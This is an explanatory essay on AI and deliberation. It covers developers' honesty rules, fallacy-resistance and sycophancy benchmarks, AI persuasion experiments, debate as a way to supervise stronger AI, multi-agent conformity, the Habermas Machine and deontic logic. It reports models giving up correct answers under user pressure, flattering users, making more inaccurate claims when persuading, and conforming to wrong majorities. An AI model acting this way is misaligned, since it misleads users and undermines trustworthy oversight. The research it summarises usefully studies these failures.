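One objection is that no real discussion meets the conditions, because time runs out, some people speak better than others, and employees rarely contradict their employers. Habermas accepts this, and treats the conditions as idealisations that participants have to assume are met well enough and can use to criticise the discussion they are in. The philosopher Nancy Fraser made a more damaging criticism in 1990. She argued that when people merely set aside their differences in status and talk as if they were equals, the discussion favours those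 with higher status. If she is right, acting as if the conditions held can make a discussion less fair.

A machine can meet some of the conditions more easily than a person can. It can answer the same question twenty times without losing patience, and it has no reputation to protect in the discussion. Users may also contradict a chatbot when they would never contradict a consultant. But as far as anyone knows, a machine has no needs to express, and it loses nothing if the decision goes badly. Having no personal stake does not make it neutral, because the company that trained it has interests and has decided in advance some of what it will say.

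Inclusion is the hardest condition for an assistant to meet. When the father talks to the assistant about his secret, his daughter is affected, but she isn't there to correct the assistant's account of her likely objections. Millions of people may have similar conversations with the same model, and none of them hear the others' objections. Someone who knows the flaw in an argument can point it out to everyone at a public meeting, but a user who finds it in a private conversation usually corrects it only for herself. A slight slant in the model, meanwhile, reaches all of these users. Mediating systems such as the Habermas Machine, discussed later, address part of this problem by bringing several people's views into one exchange.

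### What developers prescribe

The companies that build language models now publish rules for how those models should talk. Two of the most detailed are the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 and OpenAI's Model Spec, which since February 2025 has included a chapter on seeking the truth together with the user.

The constitution's standard of honesty is stricter than most people's. It rules out white lies and false impressions created by technically true statements or selective framing. If the daughter asks how her father is, the assistant would break this rule by saying "He ate a good breakfast" to make her think all was well. It may, however, openly decline to answer. The Model Spec likewise tells the assistant not to mislead users by making false statements or withholding facts that would change their understanding.

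The constitution forbids techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass a person's reason, and it permits appeals to emotion only where they are accurate and relevant. It also suggests a test for manipulation: if the model would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. The Model Spec says the assistant must not steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, and it counts selective emphasis as steering. SocrAPP's one-sided questions could break that rule even though each question is fair.

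Both documents call for balance on contested questions, and both warn against presenting a fringe view as equal to a well-supported one. The constitution compares the model's role to that of a judge, mediator or civil servant, who serves people of every political outlook and normally doesn't share their own. It also says the model should support people's independent thinking, but it accepts reliance that the person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who wants a working program may not want to learn programming. The father's case is less clear, since he might be glad to let the assistant decide for him today and regret the habit a year later.

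These documents describe what the companies want, but the models may not comply. Compliance is an especially pressing question for the rule on disagreement. The Model Spec says the assistant should not change its stance solely to agree with the user, and the constitution also says the model should avoid flattery.

### Holding on to a true answer

*Truth or Sophistry?* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can keep a correct answer when someone argues badly against it. The three-step test uses LoFa, a benchmark of 1,952 questions, each with one verifiable answer and about ten fallacious arguments.

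1. Ask the question. If the model gets it wrong, stop.
2. State the false answer without any argument. If the model accepts it, stop.
3. Present up to three arguments for the false answer that use one type of fallacy, and ask the question again after each.

Oxygen is the most abundant element in the earth's crust. An example of a hasty generalisation is to argue that silicon must be the most abundant because the ground is covered in sand, which is mostly silicon dioxide.

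The table shows how often, in per cent, models that passed the first two steps had not switched to a wrong answer after three arguments. Some averages printed in the paper don't match its detailed results, so the table gives averages of the detailed results over the four sets of questions.

| Model | All ten fallacies | Equivocation | Appeal to authority | Circular reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
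| Llama 3.1 8B | 62 | 26 | 59 | 77 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 | 20 | 72 | 83 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 77 | 29 | 80 | 93 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66 | 56 | 40 | 70 |
| GPT-4 | 84 | 80 | 67 | 89 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89 | 87 | 80 | 93 |

Larger Llama models resisted fallacies better overall, but size hardly helped against equivocation, which changes the meaning of a word partway through an argument. The GPT models were weakest against appeals to authority. On one set of questions, GPT-4 resisted these only 39% of the time. Asking it to reason step by step lowered that to 37%, but raised its resistance to straw-man arguments from 61% to 75%. Shen and colleagues ran the closed models in mid-2025, and all six are now old, so the differences between fallacies are more informative than the scores.

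Two features of the test limit what the scores mean. The programs that wrote the arguments could use invented "facts" as well as true ones. A model that changes its answer because of a made-up expert finding may be reasoning properly from false evidence, as a person who couldn't check it might. The test also contains no good arguments for changing an answer. A model that ignored everything its user said would score 100%, and so would one that answered "I'm not sure" every time after the second step, because LoFa counts uncertainty as resistance.

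### Agreeing to please

Sycophancy is agreeing with users against the evidence. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users and endorsed their views too readily. The company said one likely cause was an added training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so training a model on their ratings teaches it to agree.

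*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) challenged three models' answers to mathematical and medical questions. The models gave way in 58% of cases, switching to a correct answer in 44% and to a wrong one in 15%. Challenges that cited a source caused the most changes to wrong answers, which fits the LoFa results on authority. The paper calls both kinds of change sycophancy. The term can fit even a correction, because a model may correct itself only because the user sounded displeased. That is a bad reason to change an answer, and it might have led the model to drop a right answer just as easily.

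Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, came closer to isolating the social pressure. They showed models an answer and a counterargument, with the counterargument presented either as a user's reply in a conversation or side by side with the answer for the model to compare. The models endorsed the counterargument more often when it came from the user. The reasons were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the conversational setting.

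Personal disputes often have no correct answer, but researchers can test whether a model judges them consistently. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gave eleven models moral conflicts as told by each side. In 48% of cases, the models told both sides that they were not in the wrong. Such an assistant could tell a father that he was right to keep a secret and his daughter that she was right to feel betrayed. Both might have a point, but neither would learn why the other disagreed.

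### Conceding and yielding

A participant who gives up a claim concedes to a reason if something in the argument bears on the claim, and otherwise yields to pressure. Walton defines the first case more precisely in his account of rational persuasion, where one person persuades another of a claim if the second person did not already accept it but accepts every premise offered, and the argument is valid by the standards they agreed on at the start. The second person must then accept the claim unless she has further arguments against it. Anger and repetition create no such obligation because they supply no premises.

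Rules can also produce sycophancy in an agent that has no wish to please. Prakken describes a protocol by Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud in which each participant reasons from her own beliefs together with whatever the other has asserted. Suppose White believes q and believes that q implies p, while Black believes q is false. White claims p. Black has no argument against p itself, and White's assertion gives her a trivial argument for it ("p, therefore p"), so she has to concede. Black could have countered White's only real reason for p by objecting to q, but White never had to state that reason. A language model is in a somewhat similar position, because whatever the user writes becomes part of the text it responds to.

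Prakken suggests two repairs. Participants could reason only from their own beliefs and commitments, or they could weigh an assertion by the reliability of its source. The second is better for an assistant, because what people say is often good evidence. The father knows better than anyone whether the tablets make him dizzy, but his assurance that stopping them is safe deserves much less weight, and repeating it should not add any. The same protocol bars participants from repeating a move, which would remove at least the pressure of repetition.

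A fair test of this ability would give models four kinds of challenge: sound arguments against a wrong answer, fallacious arguments against a right one, and insistence without argument against each. A good partner in discussion would change its answer only in the first case. LoFa covers two of the four, and a model can pass both by stubbornly keeping its answer. A model can also be stubborn in a subtler way, by repeatedly narrowing a claim to avoid withdrawing it, as many did when Henselmans and colleagues questioned them.

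Anthropic's constitution makes one exception to the duty to answer or withdraw. It lists a few actions that the model must never take, such as helping to build weapons capable of mass casualties. If someone makes a seemingly compelling argument for one of these actions, the model may grant that the argument is interesting and plausible, but it must still decline. In Habermas's terms, this puts a conclusion beyond discussion. The best defence of the rule is that some of the millions of people who talk to the model will try one clever argument after another, and a single success could be catastrophic. The rule also lets the model admit that it has no answer to an argument, because the admission does not commit it to act. The drawback is that if one of these prohibitions is wrong, users cannot change it by arguing with the model, and anyone who objects has to persuade the company.

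## Do people reason better when a machine joins the discussion?

A model could follow all these rules and still leave people reasoning no better than before. Researchers have measured whether adding a machine to a discussion changes people's minds, makes their judgments more accurate, and helps groups reach decisions that their members endorse. One of these effects can occur without the others. If the assistant persuades the father to ring his doctor by citing a study it made up, he has changed his mind and acted sensibly, but for a bad reason.

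### Changing people's minds

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 adults in the UK talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to argue for it, and rated it again. The conversations averaged nine minutes. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference between these final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

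The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence, which moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some other techniques, such as recasting the issue in terms of the listener's own moral values, did worse than that basic instruction. Giving the model personal information about the listener added less than half a point on average. Later training mattered more than size. Based on the fitted trend, ten times as much computing power would add 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that were the same size and differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart.

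Hackenburg and colleagues then used a language model with web search to check 466,769 of the models' claims, and it rated 81% of them accurate. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. But the models tended to be less accurate in the most persuasive settings. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Falsehood itself doesn't seem to increase persuasion. When the researchers told a Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The drop in accuracy may happen because a model that has to produce many facts quickly runs short of true ones.

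In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared several leading models with human persuaders in four experiments, with a total of 18,978 conversations. The first three experiments used ten statements about UK policy. The table shows how much each kind of persuader changed people's views, compared with a non-political chat.

| Persuader | Preparation | Shift in points |
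|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | none | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | about 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of these debaters after coaching | about 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
| AI | – | about 12.9 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The coaching tool let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The tool narrowed the gap, although the debaters' own improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

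The AI's advantage came from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the different groups of people and versions of the AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants were also poor at noticing errors. Whether they felt a partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of that partner's claims that were false.

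Thirty-seven claims is about six per reply, which leaves people little time to ask critical questions about any of them. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations for the effect of quantity. Each claim may add a little weight, more claims may make it more likely that one matters to the listener, or people may take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case. People could still be weighing reasons in the first two cases, but in the third they would be responding to quantity alone, so a long list of poor reasons would work as well as a long list of good ones.

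The fourth experiment tested behaviour. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to the AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

Most of the effect on attitudes did not last. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new donation decision. One conversation therefore seems to have little long-term influence, but people talk to assistants repeatedly, and the experiments did not test months of conversations about the same issue. The participants were also paid to complete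 a text conversation with a stranger. Someone they have known for years, such as a daughter talking to her father, may persuade them in ways that these canvassers could not.

### Judging after a debate

Policy statements have no agreed right answer, so the persuasion experiments can't show whether people moved closer to the truth. Debate experiments can, because they use questions with known answers. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two equally capable systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model decides between them. The researchers hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie.

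*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the early results, which were mixed. In 2022, short debates did not make judges more accurate on questions about a text. In experiments in 2023 and 2024, debate helped if the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. Without that advantage, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

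Two newer studies test whether debate can correct people who start with a mistaken belief. Both compare it with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Participants judged factual claims, such as that cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones, before and after three rounds of either consultancy with one copy of GPT-4o or debate between two. They could question the models in both formats.

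Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy, which uses a single adviser, lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. The danger of a single adviser is clearest when a judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. About half of these judges switched. Debate improved accuracy by about seven points for both judges with mainstream views and sceptics. Consultancy lowered the accuracy of the mainstream group but raised that of the sceptics, so debate's final advantage was 15.2 points for the mainstream group and 4.7 for the sceptics. The 4.7-point difference could be due to chance.

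Carro and colleagues used ten little-known scientific and technological developments as topics, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy.

The gain from debate is statistically significant but less impressive than it looks, because the debate group started below the 50% that guessing between two answers would give. The published percentages imply about 92 judges in this group, too few to be confident that 57.6% is better than guessing. The COVID-19 study is stronger evidence because its judges started well above chance. Both studies suggest that hearing a second side protects people from a persuasive but mistaken adviser.

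Several judges may be more accurate than one. When Carro and colleagues took a majority vote of people's answers after the debate, the result was right 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% if they weighted votes by confidence. Talking the debate over in small groups did not improve individual accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% afterwards.

Language models are less reliable as judges. Rahman and colleagues found that models given personas resembling their participants reached 78.5% accuracy after debates, better than the participants themselves. Carro and colleagues tested models without assigned beliefs. After debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (narrowly missing statistical significance), and the small model Gemma 3's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. These models answered most questions correctly beforehand, so the debates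 had more chances to mislead them than to correct them.

### When models talk one another out of the truth

In multi-agent debate, several models discuss a question until they agree, and the user gets the result. This can make the answer worse, even if a discussion between two models can help a person.

Carro and colleagues formed panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and prompted each copy with either a true or a false general belief about the topic. Each panel read a debate between two other models, then discussed it. When the panels had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Accuracy also fell, from 92.6% to 81.9%, in panels where the majority held the true belief. Copies in the minority changed their answers 53.8% of the time, compared with 5.1% for copies in the majority. When consensus wasn't required, copies that were alone in being right switched to the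 majority's answer somewhat more often than copies that were alone in being wrong.

The researchers had assigned these beliefs, and a model may give up an assigned belief more easily than a conclusion it reached itself. But conformity also appears without assigned beliefs. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave five copies of GPT-4o difficult multiple-choice questions on which the copies disagreed. In 37% of cases, a copy changed its answer when it reconsidered the question alone, so not every change in a debate is due to the other participants. Of the answers that stayed the same on reconsideration, 29.3% changed to another copy's answer when the model saw the others' answers without their reasons. Showing the reasons made individual copies more accurate, but the majority vote was no better than after solitary reflection, and the discussion used 57% more text.

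Another participant's answer can be evidence even when it comes without reasons. A doctor who learns that four colleagues disagree with her diagnosis should reconsider it. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than that of four doctors with different training. This may be why variety helped in experiments by Carro and colleagues, where panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, with varied personas, improved from 58.3% to 64.3% through discussion.

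A wrong answer also becomes harder to detect once everyone shares it. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* finds that a single round of debate removes nearly all disagreement, and that by the third round every wrong decision is unanimous. An extra verification vote corrected errors when it was held before the debate but had no effect afterward. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), which tested models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, also reports more unanimous errors and only limited gains in accuracy. Someone who asks a panel of debating models about a medicine would see full agreement and reasonably find it reassuring. She would learn more from the answers the models gave before the debate.

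### A statement the group can endorse

Many discussions have to end in a decision that people with different values can accept. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a system built for this at Google DeepMind. It works with small groups, usually of five, and takes about 15 minutes per question.

1. Opinions. Each member privately writes a short paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
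2. Candidates. A language model writes many possible group statements based on these opinions.
3. Predicted rankings. A second model predicts, from each member's opinion, how that person would rank the candidates.
4. Aggregation. The program treats the predicted rankings as votes in an election and shows the group the leading statements. The members then rank these themselves, and the same voting rule picks a winner.
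5. Critique. Each member privately writes what is wrong with the winning statement.
6. Revision. The system writes and selects new statements in the same way, using the critiques as well as the opinions. The members rank them, and finally choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The voting rule matters because the statement with the most first places may be one that many people dislike. Suppose five relatives discuss what the assistant may tell the family about the father's health. Statement A lets it tell them everything, B nothing, and C only about emergencies. The model predicts that two relatives rank them A, C, B, two rank them B, C, A, and one ranks them C, A, B. Only one puts C first, but three of the five prefer C to A, and three prefer C to B. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) name the Schulze method as a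 suitable rule. It would choose C, because it always selects a statement that beats every other one in pairwise contests, if there is one. It also keeps near-identical statements from splitting the vote.

In tests that removed parts of the system, this simulated election contributed most to how strongly people endorsed the statements. It gives everyone an equal vote but can be unfair if the model predicts some people's preferences less accurately, for example because they write in non-standard English.

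The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. In the comparison with human mediators, 439 people took part in 75 groups, and one member of each group wrote a statement for the others. The group preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The human mediators were given instructions and offered a bonus, but they were not professionals, and this comparison left out the critique phase. The result therefore doesn't show that the machine would beat an experienced mediator who could revise a draft.

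Critiques improved the machine's statements. Members preferred the revised version in 64% to 68% of cases. In a further experiment, people also ranked it above new statements from a machine that had not seen their critiques. Critiques also gave dissenters more influence. On average, 29% of a group held the minority view. By the researchers' measure of meaning, that view had a weight of 29% in the first statement and 36% in the revised one.

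Groups were also less divided afterwards. The gap between the larger side's share of the group and the smaller side's grew by about eight percentage points on average. In a representative sample of 200 people who discussed nine questions over three weeks, views moved in a consistent direction on five, for example towards reducing the prison population. However, the machine does not check facts and the sessions had no expert testimony, so people could converge on a mistaken view.

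### Mediation without conversation

The members of these groups never speak to one another. Each writes to the machine and reads its replies. If one relative thinks that B is cruel, the relative who proposed B may see a softened version of that objection in the next draft, but she can't ask him why he thinks so, and he doesn't have to defend it. In terms of the dialogue systems described earlier, nobody takes on commitments towards anyone else. The system finds a text that people will accept, whereas Habermas wanted people to reach agreement by answering one another's reasons.

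Several critics have developed this objection. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in discussion, and that Habermas never said deliberation should be steered towards consensus. Palomo Hernández points out that choosing what to optimise already assumes a view of what deliberation is for. *Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM commentary on the experiments, argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation.

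Tessler and colleagues concede that people who never meet may not build trust or empathy, but reply that privacy lets people say what they think without worrying how others will see them. Participants reported often learning about other views and almost never feeling pressure to adopt one. The statement can also record a disagreement, and members remain free to reject it. The most important part of the defence is that the method could include many more people. A thousand people can't hold one conversation, but a machine could combine statements from a hundred groups of ten, then from groups of groups, giving some say to people who would otherwise be left out.

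The experiments can't settle whether this kind of mediation is better than conversation. In the condition that Tessler and colleagues describe as an unmediated exchange of views, 372 people read and rated one another's opinions, and their groups became no less divided. But they could not reply to one another either, so the comparison shows only that the machine's statements reduced division more than reading other people's opinions did. The defence of mediation is fairly convincing for a large public consultation, where the alternative is a survey. It is weaker for a family, whose members can talk to one another and will have to live with the result.

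Later projects differ in whether people deliberate with one another directly. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, and proposes that AI representatives deliberate on their behalf. This reduces the effort but removes people even further from each other's reasons. Tessler and colleagues describe a Stanford platform where people deliberate by video and software moderates. Participants rated these discussions as highly as those with human moderators, including on whether the group had considered opposing arguments.

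Public acceptance is uncertain in either case. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the Habermas Machine could be used for political parties' platforms and in school boards and neighbourhood associations. They also ask whether people would still write honestly once the outcome had real consequences, since someone who learned how the system weighs opinions could exaggerate her own to shift the statement in her favour.

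## Why are social norms hard to write down as formal rules?

Suppose the five relatives agree on their compromise that the assistant may tell the family about the father's health only in an emergency. One way to make the assistant follow this norm is to translate it into a formula. A program can then compute what the norm requires in a given case, and the family can check the results before anything goes wrong. Logicians have tried to formalize obligations in general since the 1950s, and they had trouble even with much simpler cases.

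### A logic of "ought"

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, prohibition and permission. The standard version, which grew out of a 1951 paper by the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, adds one operator to ordinary propositional logic. Op means "it ought to be that p". Something is forbidden if O¬p holds, where ¬ means "not", and permitted (Pp) if it is not forbidden. Two axioms and a rule govern the operator:

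- K: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If it ought to be that q holds whenever p does, and p ought to hold, then q ought to hold.
- D: Op → Pp. Whatever is obligatory is also permitted.
- Necessitation: if p is a theorem of the logic, then so is Op.

Since Pp is short for ¬O¬p, axiom D rules out having both Op and O¬p. *On How Kelsenian Jurisprudence and Intuitionistic Logic help to avoid Contrary-to-Duty paradoxes* (2018) describes this as meaning that obligations cannot conflict.

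Op, read as "p ought to be the case", is true if p holds in every ideal world, where everyone does everything they ought to do. Because nobody in these worlds breaks a norm, they are a poor guide for someone who has already broken one.

### Chisholm's paradox

Roderick Chisholm turned this weakness into a contradiction in 1963. His example, which *Deontic modality based on preference* (2014) restates, is about a man called Jones whose neighbours need help. With g for "Jones goes" and t for "Jones tells them he is coming", the natural translation is:

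1. Og: he ought to go.
2. O(g → t): it ought to be that if he goes, he tells them.
3. ¬g → O¬t: if he does not go, he ought not to tell them.
4. ¬g: he does not go.

The contradiction takes four more lines:

5. O(g → t) → (Og → Ot), by axiom K.
6. Ot, from lines 1, 2 and 5.
7. O¬t, from lines 3 and 4.
8. ¬(Ot ∧ O¬t), by axiom D, which contradicts lines 6 and 7.

The four sentences don't sound contradictory in English. Jones has let his neighbours down, and he would make it worse by having them wait for him. But the formal version contains a contradiction, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. A program working from it could therefore derive any obligation, including that Jones ought to burn down his neighbours' house.

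Lines 2 and 3 look alike in English but have different forms in the logic, so the obvious repair is to give them the same form. If line 2 becomes g → Ot, line 6 no longer follows, because Jones doesn't go. But in this logic an "if" sentence is true whenever its condition is false, so line 4 alone implies g → Ot, and it also implies "if he goes, he ought to burn their house down". The logic also combines the remaining obligations, Og and O¬t, into O(g ∧ ¬t), which means he ought to go unannounced.

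Suppose instead that line 3 becomes O(¬g → ¬t). This removes line 7 and with it the contradiction, but the new sentence follows from line 1, whereas none of the four English sentences follows from the others. To derive it, note that g → (¬g → ¬t) is a truth of logic, so necessitation gives O(g → (¬g → ¬t)), and K together with Og then gives O(¬g → ¬t). The same steps give O(¬g → t), so the logic doesn't settle what Jones should do if he stays at home.

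Logicians call an obligation such as the one in line 3 contrary-to-duty, because it takes effect only when someone has violated another obligation. People have many such norms, including ones about what to do when they are late, have forgotten a birthday or have repeated something they shouldn't have. The home-care assistant needs them too. It ought to keep the father's secret, and as long as it does, it ought not to tell him that his daughter knows. If it lets the secret slip, it ought to tell him so. Once that happens, these norms lead to a contradiction in standard deontic logic about what the assistant should say to him.

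### Repairs and what they cost

All the main repairs stop treating "if p, then q ought to be" as an ordinary "if" sentence. One approach replaces the division between ideal worlds and the rest with a ranking from best to worst. The conditional obligation O(q/p) is true if q holds in the best worlds where p holds. For Jones, the best worlds are those where he goes and tells his neighbours. Worlds where he stays at home and says nothing rank next, and all others rank lower. Og is true because he goes in the best worlds overall, O(t/g) is true because he tells his neighbours in the best worlds where he goes, and O(¬t/¬g) is true because he says nothing in the best worlds where he stays at home. The sentences are consistent, and a different ranking can make any one of the three obligations false without affecting the others.

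The drawback is that the logic doesn't let Jones, who stays at home, infer that he ought to say nothing. A plain obligation depends on the best worlds overall, and in those he tells his neighbours he is coming. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) distinguishes factual detachment, which infers an obligation when its condition holds, from deontic detachment, which infers it when the condition ought to hold. The ranking supports only deontic detachment. José Carmo and Andrew Jones designed a logic with separate operators for what ideally ought to be and what ought to be now that someone has committed a violation. Their logic lets Jones infer that he ought to say nothing, but the program must be told which facts he can still change. Someone also has to supply the ranking, and just ten yes-or-no facts produce 1,024 situations to rank.

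Input/output logic, which David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre developed, treats a norm as a pair (condition, obligation) rather than a sentence that could be true or false. The input is a set of facts, and the output is the obligations whose conditions those facts meet. If the output is inconsistent, the logic uses the largest sets of norms whose output is consistent. Jones's three norms yield three such sets, each missing one norm, and their outputs differ on whether he should tell his neighbours. The user can also require the output to be consistent with the fact that he doesn't go. Only the set without the duty to go then remains, and its output is that he ought not to tell them.

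That is good advice about what to do next. But the output no longer includes Jones's duty to go, so anyone who wants to know whether he owes his neighbours an apology has to check the original list of norms.

Van Berkel and Strasser, in *Reasoning With and About Norms in Logical Argumentation*, add explanations to this logic by turning it into one of Dung's graphs. Some arguments conclude that an obligation holds. Others conclude that a norm does not apply, and these attack every argument that uses the norm. For Jones there are four:

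- a: he is not going, so by the third norm he ought not to tell them.
- b: the output has to fit the fact that he is not going, so the duty to go does not apply.
- c: he ought to go.
- d: he ought to go, and if he goes he ought to tell them, so he ought to tell them.

Argument b attacks c and d, and nothing attacks a or b, so a and b are accepted. If Jones asks why he shouldn't tell them, the program can point to a. If he asks what is wrong with d, it can point to b. Van Berkel and Strasser prove that the stable extensions of such graphs match the largest consistent sets of norms exactly, so the program can give these explanations without changing its conclusions. They leave priorities between norms to later work.

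Van Berkel and Strasser's method can also reach a different conclusion from ASPIC+. Suppose you ought to invite a colleague to dinner, and if you invite him you ought to invite his wife too, but you ought not to invite her because she and your sister don't speak. They point out that with norms like these, an approach based on ASPIC+ keeps the first duty, since nothing attacks it directly, and treats only the wife's invitation as disputed. Their own method also produces an argument that the duty to invite the colleague does not apply. That seems reasonable for a dinner party, but wrong if the first duty is to ring the father's doctor, the second is to mention the tablets during the call, and the third is to mention them to nobody. Most people would want the assistant to ring anyway and think about what to say.

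Defeasible deontic logic, a third repair, adds obligations, permissions and prohibitions to the kind of defeasible rules that ASPIC+ uses. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, describe how it reaches a conclusion. The program needs an applicable rule for the conclusion, and must then deal with every rule for the opposite, either by showing that the rule's conditions are not met or by finding an applicable rule that outranks it. Jones's norms could become:

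- r1: ⇒ he ought to go
- r2: he goes ⇒ he ought to tell them
- r3: he does not go ⇒ he ought not to tell them

Since he doesn't go, r1 and r3 apply and r2 does not. The program concludes that he ought to go and that he ought not to tell them, so it keeps both the duty he violated and the advice he needs. However, it no longer infers from his duty to go that he ought to be planning to tell them. A designer can restore that inference by letting the duty to go trigger r2, but r2 and r3 then conflict, and the program reaches no conclusion about telling unless someone ranks them.

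### Violations and exceptions

Some logicians have tried to solve Chisholm's paradox by recording when each obligation holds. Jones ought to go until it is too late, and he ought to stay silent only after that. This doesn't help with James Forrester's paradox, which *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) also treats, because its two obligations apply to the same act at the same moment. One ought not to kill, but if one kills, one ought to kill gently. A gentle killing is a killing, so by necessitation and K, whoever ought to kill gently ought to kill.

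In an example from the same paper, you ought not to kill a dog called Fido, but you ought to if he is attacking a child. This has nearly the same form as Forrester's example but a different meaning. The attack is an exception to the norm, so someone who kills Fido to save the child hasn't violated it, whereas the gentle murderer has still committed murder.

A system that deals with people has to tell these cases apart, since only a violation calls for an apology. If the assistant tells the daughter because her father has collapsed, it can explain itself to him without admitting fault, but if it tells her through carelessness, it should apologise. In van Berkel and Strasser's graphs, the violated norm and the norm with an exception are both labelled "not applicable", so the label alone does not distinguish them. The reasons given in the attacking argument can show which case it is.

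### What no logic can supply

The repairs determine what follows from norms already entered, but social norms are hard to enter. For example, "keep what he told you in confidence" lapses if he is in danger, if a court orders the assistant to speak, if he has already told his daughter, or if the secret was a surprise birthday party that took place last week. Each exception is obvious once somebody mentions it, but nobody could complete the list. Defeasible rules let a designer add an exception without rewriting the rest, but until she adds it, the program follows the rule even where the exception should apply. She could write "unless there is a good enough reason not to", which covers every case but gives the program nothing it can check.

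Another problem is that the words in a norm don't settle every case. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a park. It clearly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers roller skates or a toy car. Hart called this open texture, and he thought careful drafting could not remove it because nobody can foresee every case. The relatives' compromise depends on the word "emergency". A heart attack is an emergency and a single missed tablet usually isn't, but three days of dizziness might be. A designer could define an emergency as a pulse below 40, which the program can test, but the relatives would also want to hear about a fall, so this is no longer the norm they agreed on.

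People follow many norms that nobody has ever stated. In the 1960s the sociologist Harold Garfinkel asked students to behave in their parents' homes as if they were lodgers, speaking formally and only when spoken to. Their families were bewildered and often angry, and some asked whether the student was ill. Few of these parents, if asked for the rules of the house, would have listed "don't be too polite to us". Similarly, no one has told the assistant not to answer "How is he?" by reading out the father's weight and bowel movements.

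Bicchieri's definition ties every social norm to a population, so a formula also needs to state whose norm it is. In some families, adult children expect to hear about a parent's diagnosis before the parent does, while in others telling the children first would be a betrayal. A son-in-law from one kind of family may ask about a father-in-law from the other. A program also can't always work out a group's norms from their purpose, because some norms are arbitrary (a later section discusses how systems might learn those).

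Norms also change without notice. Unlike a law, which a legislature repeals on a particular date, a social norm fades as people stop expecting it of one another. Calling someone without messaging first was once ordinary, but some people now find it intrusive. A rule that was accurate when the family installed the assistant may be out of date a few years later.

Finally, people disagree about what a norm means and who gets to decide. Horner and colleagues stress that every formal version of a law is an interpretation, and that only courts can give an authoritative one, and only for the provisions that come before them. They report an experiment in which three experienced coders translated the same parts of the Australian Copyright Act into defeasible deontic logic. When the coders worked independently, none of their rules were identical, and only about 3% had the same meaning. After they agreed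 on a shared list of terms and tried again, between 26% and 53% of the rules had the same meaning.

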